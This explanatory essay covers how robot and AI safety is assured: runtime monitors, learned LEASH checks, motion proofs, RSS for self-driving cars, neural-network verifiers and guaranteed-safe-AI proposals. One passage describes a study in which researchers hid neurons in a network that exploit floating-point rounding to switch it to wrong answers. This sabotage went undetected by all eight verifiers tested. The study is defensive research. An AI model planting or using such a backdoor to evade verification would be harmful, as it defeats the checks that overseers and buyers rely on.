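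The monitor also needs a model of how the robot moves. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to brake at γ²h, which is 0.7 m/s² at a gap of 1.2 m and a gain of 1 per second. A designer who wants a faster robot might double the gain, which doubles the permitted speed to 1.4 m/s but quadruples the required braking to 2.8 m/s². The robot can brake at 3.3 m/s² on a dry floor but only about 1.7 m/s² on a wet floor that halves its grip. With the doubled gain, it therefore overruns the limit on the wet floor even though the monitor's calculations are correct.

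The backup has to work in the situation where the monitor triggers it. Braking is a good backup for a wheeled robot carrying a light box at knee height, but a poor one for a humanoid in mid-stride, which could fall, or for a robot pouring from a kettle, which would keep pouring if it froze.

Finally, the monitor has to finish its check in time. A simple computer can do the arithmetic above in well under a millisecond, but a large model used as a monitor can be far too slow. When Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model as a checker, each check took about 20 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 32 metres. Hansen and Xu's model was much faster, but its estimates of exactly when an event happened in a video were off by 0.96 seconds on average. The same person would walk about 1.5 metres in that time.

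A maker can handle each of these by adding a safety margin, such as assuming that every person is 0.3 m closer than the cameras indicate and that every floor is wet. The robot then works more slowly, and the safety claim holds only if the margins are large enough.

### Harms of meaning

A care robot might gently hand a patient the wrong medicine. As in Barez's kettle example, the harmful movement is identical to the harmless one, so no limit on position, speed or force can prevent it. Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that control barrier functions handle only hazards that someone can specify in advance as limits on the robot's state. A path without collisions may still end in damage, as when Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water in their tests.

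Engineers can turn some harms that depend on what an object is, or who it is for, into conditions that a simple device can check. In Alt's laboratory tasks, each vessel had a tracking number that the model could use to look up its contents. A maker could also lock the gripper until the software has looked up the number and found no conflict. Similarly, the care robot could scan barcodes on the bottle and the patient's wristband. This only works if everything is labelled correctly, so it would not help with an unmarked cup on a kitchen table.

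For the rest, the checker has to interpret the scene, which at present requires another learned model. Zhu and colleagues propose a system, also called LEASH, that puts three such checks around a robot's main model. One reviews the task before planning starts, another reviews each proposed action, and the last reviews certain steps that are hard to undo, currently opening the gripper and pouring. For each check, a small, fast model uses the camera images to assign a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything at or below a threshold. The main model and the checks follow the same written safety rules.

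Zhu and colleagues tested this on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. They counted near-harms, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

| Model | Harm in simulation, without and with the checks | Harm on a physical robot, without and with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% → 0% | 15% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% → 1% | 38% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% → 6% | 15% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 13% | not tested |
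| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 23% → 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 77% → 38% |

The checks added less than 2% to task time for the two models on which Zhu and colleagues measured it, and robots completed a larger share of tasks safely with every model. These are impressive results for a method that requires no retraining, but the zeros on the physical robot come from only 13 runs per model. The checks are also trained networks that judge images, so they share some of the weaknesses they are meant to correct. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the written rules. Part of the harm from the two weakest models came from unsteady movement rather than bad decisions, and a conventional monitor might have caught some of that movement.

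### Three kinds of protection compared

The table compares the protections a maker might mean when it says a robot "cannot" do something. LEASH's checks are outside the main model, like a monitor, but they resemble trained restraint in all three rows.

| | Interlock | Safety monitor | Trained restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | A few that a simple device can detect and stop, such as someone opening a gate while the arm moves | Those that a designer can express as positions, speeds or forces, such as driving too close to a person | Potentially any, including the wrong medicine, but none with certainty |
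| Assumptions | The sensor detects the person, nobody has bypassed it, and stopping is safe | Position estimates are correct, the dynamics are known, the backup works, and there is enough time | The scene resembles the training, and the model recognises the hazard and acts on it |
| Testability | High: parts have failure rates, and a tester can open the gate | Mixed: engineers can prove the rule for a model of the robot, but have to test each assumption separately | Low: testers can only sample scenes, and results may change with the wording, the robot or an update |

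From left to right in the table, coverage grows as testability falls. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their survey: the checks that took the least time and fewest resources to consult gave users the least information about whether the robot had really done well.

### The case for learned safety

Barez's call for safeguards that do not depend on the AI comes close to trusting only the left-hand column. This seems correct for a heavy arm near a face, but an interlock, however low its failure rate, does not stop a robot from giving someone the wrong medicine. More of the possible harms will be of this kind as robots move into homes and hospitals. George Pappas, a co-author of the paper that GRASP Lab summarises, says that robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous", but nobody has a way to build such judgement into a relay.

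Learned safety also improves as the models improve. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-6 Luna caused harm more than five times as often as GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions. No regulator would accept an 11% harm rate near people, but buyers should still consider the difference between models.

Apart from unreliability, the main objection is that a model can become safe by becoming useless. One commercial robot model that Zhu and colleagues tested caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed only 28% of the tasks safely. On the physical robot, four leading models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, and many of them made little attempt to. That may be the right response to a cleaver, but a kitchen robot that never hands anyone a knife is of limited use, and its owner will be tempted to word instructions to get around the restriction.

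In practice, makers combine learned policies with separate safety systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about whether an action makes sense and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when necessary. This is sensible as long as the lower-level systems also act when the model fails to trigger them.

To prevent the robot from delivering the wrong medicine, a hospital might do better to change the task. If a pharmacist loaded the robot with one patient's medicine at a time, in a locked drawer that opened only for that patient's wristband, the robot's model could not select the wrong bottle. The claim would then depend on the pharmacist, the wristband and the lock, all of which the hospital already knows how to check.

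## Proofs that a robot's motion is safe

A mathematical proof can cover every combination of position and speed that a robot and the people around it can be in. Testing each one is impossible because there are infinitely many. But the proof is about a model of the robot, so it supports a claim about the real robot only as far as the model matches it.

### The parts of a proof

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that wheeled robots can avoid obstacles safely, under several definitions of safety. Their proofs combine equations of motion, a controller, a specification and a logical derivation.

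In the equations of motion for a straight line, the robot's position changes at the rate v, its speed, and v changes at a rate between −b (full braking) and A (full acceleration). The full equations also cover curves. An obstacle may move in any direction and turn instantly, but its speed never exceeds V.

The controller is a list of permitted choices. The robot chooses again at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake, and it may stay still if it is already at rest. It may accelerate or start a new curve only if the gap to every obstacle is large enough. The proof covers any program that keeps to these choices, however it picks among them. It would cover even the warehouse robot's learned policy if a safety monitor blocked every acceleration the rule forbids.

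The specification is passive safety, which requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. If contact happens, the robot is already at rest.

The derivation has to show that no sequence of permitted choices ever violates the specification. Mitsch and colleagues do this with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no control cycle can make false. Their invariant is that a moving robot always has a gap of more than v²/2b + Vv/b, which is enough room to brake while the obstacle approaches at top speed. The condition holds at first because the robot starts at rest. If it holds at the beginning of a cycle, it still holds at the end, whatever the robot and the obstacle do within their limits, so it always holds. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the argument and carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but people had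 to supply the invariants.

### How large the gap has to be

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s², and takes up to 0.1 s to react. It brakes at only 2 m/s² to avoid throwing its box. A person walks at up to 1.6 m/s. In the worst case, the robot begins to accelerate just as the person starts walking straight towards it.

- Before its next decision, the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 = 0.105 m and reaches a speed of v + Aε = 1.1 m/s.
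- It then brakes for (v + Aε)/b = 0.55 s and covers another (v + Aε)²/2b = 0.30 m.
- The person walks for the whole 0.65 s and covers 1.04 m.

Adding the three distances and rearranging gives the gap that the robot needs before it may accelerate:

gap > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

With these figures, the required separation between the robot and the person is 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.45 m. The first term is the robot's braking distance from its current speed, the second is how far the person walks while it brakes, and the third is the extra distance needed because of the reaction delay.

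With braking of 3.3 m/s² and no acceleration during the delay, the formula gives 0.89 m, the same as the basic separation distance from the standards. The new part is the proof that the formula holds whatever curve the robot takes and however the person swerves.

A wet floor that halves the robot's braking deceleration to 1 m/s² raises the required gap to 2.63 m. If the robot still relies on a gap of 1.45 m, it can hit the person at 0.62 m/s. That is well above the 0.36 m/s that ISO's formula allows for contact with the chest, even before counting the person's own speed. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because its assumption about braking is false.

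Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for this problem, in which the robot's brakes may weaken after it accelerates on good ground. The maker must specify the worst loss of braking in advance. If braking could fall by half, the robot must keep 2.63 m clear on dry floors as well. Other versions allow for bounded errors in measured position or speed. An error of up to 0.1 m in the robot's measured position adds 0.1 m to the required gap.

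### What passive safety permits

Passive safety allows a person to walk into the stationary robot. Someone looking at a phone could walk at full speed into a box the robot is holding at chest height, and the robot would still have met its specification. Mitsch and colleagues ruled out all collisions only for obstacles that never move, such as racks, for which the warehouse robot needs a distance of 0.41 m. Nobody could rule them out for people without restricting what people do.

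The robot may also stop where a person cannot avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues define a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which leaves the other party enough room to react and stop. If a person needs 0.5 s to react and then slows at 2 m/s², the stricter property adds 1.44 m to the gap, doubling it to 2.89 m. Even then, the theorem proves only that the person could stop in time, not that they will.

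A robot could satisfy these specifications by never moving, so the same work includes proofs that the robot can reach a destination or cross an intersection. These proofs also need assumptions about other people's behaviour, such as that nobody blocks the crossing indefinitely. A safe robot in a busy aisle may still spend much of its day waiting. With the figures above, the warehouse robot could not set off while anyone was within 0.25 m.

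### Proving who is to blame

The best-known proof about driverless cars is about who causes collisions, given that some will happen. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They reject the claim that a self-driving car among human drivers will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. A car can avoid such situations only by staying parked.

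Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model meant for proving that a self-driving car never causes an accident. "Cause" is defined using a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. RSS has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

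The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration. The rear car can brake at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels while it accelerates and then brakes, as for the warehouse robot. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, since that car keeps moving forward as it brakes. If the result is negative, the distance is zero.

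Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s and the rear car can accelerate at no more than 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 m. When the gap falls below this, the rear car has to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. They also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and kept within the assumptions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the RSS rules were equations that had not been formalised in logic, so nobody could reason formally about their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used KeYmaera X to give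 a machine-checked proof for motion along a lane.

A car can kill someone without being to blame. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green, and the car is allowed to drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, though it must still take any safe evasive action available. This definition of blame is reasonable, since a human driver would probably not be blamed either. But a parent choosing a car, or a city licensing a fleet, may care more about how often the car hits pedestrians than about who is at fault.

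### How Mobileye and Intel described RSS

In October 2017 Intel presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a formula to prove the safety of autonomous vehicles. Its announcement described a "Safe State" in which the vehicle "cannot be the cause of an accident", whatever other vehicles do. But the proof in the RSS paper does depend on what other vehicles do. If the front car brakes harder than the proof assumes, the proof fails and the rear car may hit it.

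The announcement quoted Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, as saying that self-driving cars cannot avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control. Summaries could easily omit this qualification. *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars* (Baumer and Saddan, 2017) described the plan as a vehicle "that won't cause accidents". Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) stated the company's belief that any vehicle following the five rules "will never cause an accident". Readers who do not know the special meaning of "cause" will take this as an unqualified claim about crashes. Mobileye was more open than most makers in inviting outsiders to find situations that RSS could not handle.

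Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports Shashua's view that accidents are inevitable and that manufacturers and technology suppliers, not passengers, will be liable. Mobileye is one of those suppliers, so it had a commercial interest in how the rules assign blame. But it proposed that regulators set b, B and the other parameters, which would limit its influence over how blame is assigned.

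### Objections from friction, slopes and sensors

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined whether a real car could know the numbers the formula needs. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found serious difficulties in applying it. The review was not hostile, since Weast worked for Intel, which paid for the research.

Friction has the largest effect on the required following distance. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 0.05 g while the front car is on a good surface, the distance in the example rises from 40.5 to 695 m. If there is also no limit on the front car's braking, the distance is 727 m. Such a limit is hard to guarantee because owners fit better brakes and grippier tyres, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than brakes could stop it. A car that kept 700 m clear on a summer motorway would be safe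 from this hazard but impractical to use.

Slopes and bends reduce braking too. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces a car's deceleration by about 0.1 g. If the rear car is on the slope and the front car has already reached the flat, the safe distance between them grows from 40.5 to about 52 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. Conditions can also change partway through a stop or differ between the cars, for example when the front car brakes on cleared tarmac and the rear car's wheels are slightly to one side, on ice.

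Sensor readings also contain errors, and however well the software filters them, there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car, in the short time it has to react, could take enough extra readings to make that chance negligible.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions, and they supply a corrected version. The original compares only where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before then. Suppose both drive at 25 m/s, the front car brakes at 0.5 g and the rear car, after its half-second delay, brakes at 1 g. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need about 2.6 m. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, so the theorem still holds. An engineer who used the formula without that assumption would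 get a wrong answer.

The RSS paper partly answers these objections. It already allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. For sensor errors, it proposes independent sensing systems that check each other, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect these to reduce fatalities to one per billion hours of driving. A common cause such as fog or dirt could still make several of these systems fail at once.

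Koopman and colleagues' remedy is to divide the operating conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. Each set has its own distance that is proved safe, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. For example, it might become more cautious before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected any ice. The result combines a conditional claim, which the proof supports, with a probabilistic claim about how often the car misjudges its conditions. This seems the most honest way to use such a proof, but the probabilistic claim needs different evidence.

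Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the RSS paper's three authors, have since written more cautiously about safety overall. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they call the question of how safe a self-driving car has to be "unsettled".

### Three gaps between a proof and a product

The first gap is between the specification and the harm people care about. In Mitsch and colleagues' proofs, the robot is a point moving across a floor. Engineers can allow for a body of fixed shape by enlarging every obstacle, but the model doesn't include moving arms, so a warehouse robot that stood still and hit someone with a box it was swinging would satisfy passive safety.

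More detailed specifications are possible. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. This rule is exact because it depends only on where the robot is and whether the room is occupied. "Do not injure anyone" cannot be reduced to a short list of simple facts like these, so a buyer should ask for the precise statement that the maker proved and then look for injuries that it allows.

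The second gap is between the model and the world. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. They propose monitors, derived from the proof, that compare successive sensor readings with what the model allows and stop the robot if the readings fall outside it. A monitor could detect someone running at 3 m/s when the model assumes 1.6 m/s, and might stop the robot in time if the runner is still far away. It helps less on a wet floor, because the robot may detect the loss of grip only when it brakes, and it has no stronger brake to use.

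Transferring a proof to another kind of machine can widen this gap. When Mobileye agreed to buy the humanoid maker Mentee Robotics in January 2026, it listed RSS among the safety methods it would bring to humanoids. Under RSS, a vehicle usually responds to danger by braking, but braking can make a humanoid fall. A proof for humanoids would need equations for balance as well as distance.

The third gap is between the mathematics and the code and hardware that the robot runs on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that both are free of errors and leave such errors to functional safety, so anyone relying on a proof about motion still needs the failure rates of the scanners and brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes a way to narrow the gap in software by translating a verified model into Python code while preserving the safety proof. The computer must still run that code on time. If the warehouse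 robot's computer stalled for half a second, the required distance would rise from 1.45 to 3.19 m.

People can also make mistakes when they turn a formula into numbers. In Mitsch and colleagues' 2016 article, a table of minimum gaps for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, it lists 0.61 m, where the proved formula gives 1.70 m. KeYmaera had checked the theorem but not the table, and an engineer who used the table's figure would build a robot that the theorem does not cover.

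## Proofs about neural networks

The theorems about motion cover a learned policy only if a monitor blocks the movements they rule out. Another approach is to prove properties of the network itself. This works well for small networks that take a few numbers as input, such as distances and speeds, but nobody has come close to making it work for the large models that control many new robots.

A trained network is a fixed calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions. Verifying the network means choosing a set of inputs, X, and a set of allowed outputs, S, and proving that the network's output, f(x), is in S for every x in X. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A verifier is sound if every statement it declares proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of this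 kind.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the warehouse robot's speed according to where the nearest person is. Its input, x, runs from −1 (far to the left) through 0 (straight ahead) to 1 (far to the right). It has two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

Each neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive. This function, called a ReLU, is very common in real networks. The speed is a + b, in metres per second, so the robot stops for someone straight ahead and drives at 1 m/s when the person is far to one side.

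The maker wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s. The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the claim, even though the network is safe. The speed could reach 2 m/s only if the person were far left and far right at once, but the method doesn't rule this out because it treats the neurons as unrelated.

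Splitting into cases solves this. If x is positive or zero, b is 0 and the speed is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and the speed is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the claim.

Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work with better bounds. In the example, straight lines are enough. For every x in the range, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that the speed is at most 1, without splitting into cases. In a deep network the lines become less accurate with each layer, so a verifier tries them first and splits into cases only where they fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and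 colleagues, 2026) reports that the best programs combine straight-line bounds with case splitting and run both on graphics processors.

### From aircraft to camera images

Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the method widely known in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex. They applied it to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One property they checked was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

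These checks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds.

The table shows how the winner did on four of the competition's benchmarks. A case counts as solved if the program either proved the property or found an input that violates it.

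| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Robot models are much larger. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, and the largest version of Google's RT-2 had 55 billion. That is about 400 times as many as VGGNet16. These models are also built from transformers, which are harder to verify, and RT-2 was over 700,000 times the size of either vision transformer in the table's third row. (Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The designers had removed cases with known violations, so this benchmark could hardly expose a false proof.)

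Parameter counts also make the image results look stronger than they are, because each proof covers so few images. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object after an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner solved 99 of 100 cases. But if each proof covers that distance in both directions, a robot would need 50,000 proofs to travel one metre towards one object in one room.

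Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In another benchmark, a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, about 3% of the range, correctly classified only 57% of ordinary test images. The verifier could certify 35% of the test images. A robot maker could not use such a network to recognise people.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends this kind of checking to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, but again only for tiny changes to single inputs. Its method widens the calculated bounds by a safety factor. Some certificates were wrong with a factor of 1.5. The researchers found no wrong ones in 450 checks with a factor of 2, but in one setting the share of inputs they could certify fell from 54% to 40%. Because they chose the factor this way, the result rests partly on testing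 rather than on proof alone.

The control tasks at the top of the table are closest to what a robot maker needs. The verifier checks the controller together with a model of the machine it controls, and must show that the machine never leaves a safe region from any state within a bounded range. This is much like the control-barrier condition for the warehouse robot. The 12 cases yielded six proofs and six violations, so the method also finds real faults. A maker could use it on a small learned safety monitor, but Figure's balance network, with 10 million parameters, is 2,500 times the size of the largest network in that benchmark.

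### What complexity theory does and does not rule out

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. Anyone given such an input can check it quickly, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would make every other NP-complete problem quick to solve too. The result does not prove that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, although the doubling of cases suggests that it must.

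One of those problems is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns these puzzles into networks. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions becomes a network with only 700 hidden neurons, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

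NP-completeness alone does not imply that a problem requires exponential time. Claims that such problems need exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, or on a stronger version of it. Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, which Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. It is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is the P versus NP question.

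None of this speeds up verification today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Worst-case complexity was never a good guide to how long verification takes in practice. The time needed for the ACAS Xu checks fell from days to seconds while the problem remained NP-complete.

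A more lasting difficulty is that safety can be harder to prove than danger. A single bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof that no bad input exists may be enormous, because the reason a network trained on millions of examples is safe may be too long to write down.

### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs, like other software. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such answers. A program has to supply the offending input when it reports a violation, and the organisers check that input by running it through the network, but it supplies nothing comparable when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, so for now anyone who relies on a "verified" network has to trust the verifier.

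Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a real computer rounds after every step. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down. Rearranged as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum comes to 1. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

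Szász and colleagues sabotaged a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding a few neurons that detect how the computer is rounding and, under certain conditions, switch the network to wrong answers. On one graphics processor, a modified network got 98.11% of digits right when it handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one by one. All eight verifiers they tested missed both the sabotage triggered by numerical precision and the hardest version of the sabotage triggered by the order of addition.

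These networks were built to deceive, and the hardest version never activated in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output by a tiny amount, which matters only when a result is close to the limit. But the finding matters to a buyer who does not trust the supplier, and to any maker who verifies a network at one precision and then compresses it to run on the robot's own computer. The researchers suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation and verifying exactly that. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. The proof then applies only to the configuration that was verified, so a new chip may require a new proof.

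### Why "no person is struck" is not a condition on pixels

A property of ACAS Xu is easy to write down because the network's inputs are meaningful quantities such as distance and speed. "The other aircraft is far away and slow" can be written as a few inequalities. A robot's camera supplies only colour values, perhaps 150,000 per image. To specify "no person is struck" for a network that takes these values as input, someone would have to describe every combination of them that shows a person within reach. The description would have to include children, people in rain capes and people half hidden behind a rack, but exclude posters and reflections. Networks are trained to recognise people largely because nobody knows how to write such a description as a formula.

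The output is no easier, because the network produces joint positions, and whether these result in the robot hitting a person depends on where the arm is now, what it is carrying and what the person does in the next second.

Manganaris and colleagues explain that formal specifications normally apply to labels, which are true-or-false statements about each state. A simulator can supply the label "person within reach" because it stores the position of every object. On a real robot, another network has to infer the label from camera images, so the proof would depend on that network being right. Wan and colleagues make a related point about robot learning in general, which is that physical tasks lack the well-defined, easy-to-check criteria for success found in mathematics and code.

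Most proofs about image networks therefore establish a substitute property, robustness. If a network recognises a worker in one photograph, a robustness proof shows that it still does so when every pixel changes slightly, but not that it recognises workers in other photographs.

A partial solution is to verify the network together with a second one that generates its input images. In one competition benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The network being verified then uses the image to estimate the distance. Together, the two networks have five inputs instead of thousands, and the specification is that the estimate is close to the true distance. Two verification programs solved 20 of the 21 cases. A proof of this kind covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that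 these scenes resemble real roads.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general way to state such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

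For the warehouse robot, the world model might include the arms' masses, the range of floor friction, the camera's error rates and how people walk. "No person is struck" would then refer to bodies in space rather than pixels. The guarantee could also be probabilistic, for example that the chance of striking someone within the model is below one in a million per hour.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objected that proofs are about symbols, and the real world can rarely be reduced to symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dickson argued that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismissed them. He was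 mainly concerned with large-scale threats from AI, but his argument also applies to robots. Proving that a robot's gentle push never injures anyone would require a model of how a frail person falls.

Part of this problem has good answers. A world model does not have to predict what people do if it allows for everything they might do. Mitsch and colleagues' proof, for example, allows for a person moving in any direction at up to a maximum speed, so it requires no knowledge of why people walk where they do. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want world models to represent their own uncertainty.

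Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, suggest that AI could turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify. The robot would run that code, so nobody would have to prove anything about the network's billions of parameters. It is unclear how much of the robot's skill the code would retain. People turned to neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects largely because they could not write adequate code by hand.

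Dickson's objection seems strongest where a cautious model leaves the robot unable to work. A kitchen robot couldn't pour anything if it had to assume that any unlabelled liquid might be poison, whereas the warehouse only loses some time by assuming that anyone nearby might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. A robot maker could probably use cautious assumptions to offer a useful guarantee about collisions, but hardly one about all injuries.

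### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the labour alone ruled out proofs for most products. In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing methods and tools.

AI now does much of this kind of work. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's 3-SAT result, which has a formal version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI can also build verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, with no wrong answers.

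Proofs that are easy to produce would help robot makers in particular, because they update their software often. A proof that takes years is out of date before it is finished. If an AI can redo the proof for each update, a maker could refuse to release any version that lacks one. This is most realistic for monitors, stopping rules and other small pieces of code, because larger programs may have no short proof for even a skilled AI to find.

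People still need to check the specification and the world model. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's result and found it correct, though it gives a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. He could do so because specialists share exact definitions of "variable" and "running time", but "person" has no such definition. If a specification defined a person as an upright shape at least 1.2 m tall, Lean would accept a valid proof that the robot never strikes a person, even though the robot could still hit a kneeling worker.

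People may also understand less of what they are relying on. The site that hosts Anthropic's result labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". This is tolerable for a theorem, because the computer has checked the reasoning and the statement is short. The statement for a robot would include its entire world model, possibly thousands of lines of assumptions about floors, brakes, cameras and people. An AI could draft those lines and check them for contradictions. But if one line gives the robot's deceleration on wet concrete as 1.7 m/s², someone still has to measure it on the wet warehouse floor.

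## What tests and accident-free hours can show

A few braking runs can show how fast a robot slows on a wet floor, because every run produces a measurement. Accident rates are harder to measure because a reasonably safe robot rarely has accidents. A maker can only count the hours its robots have worked without hurting anyone, which is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

### The rule of three

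Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability that it works for n hours without a failure is:

P = e^(−λn)

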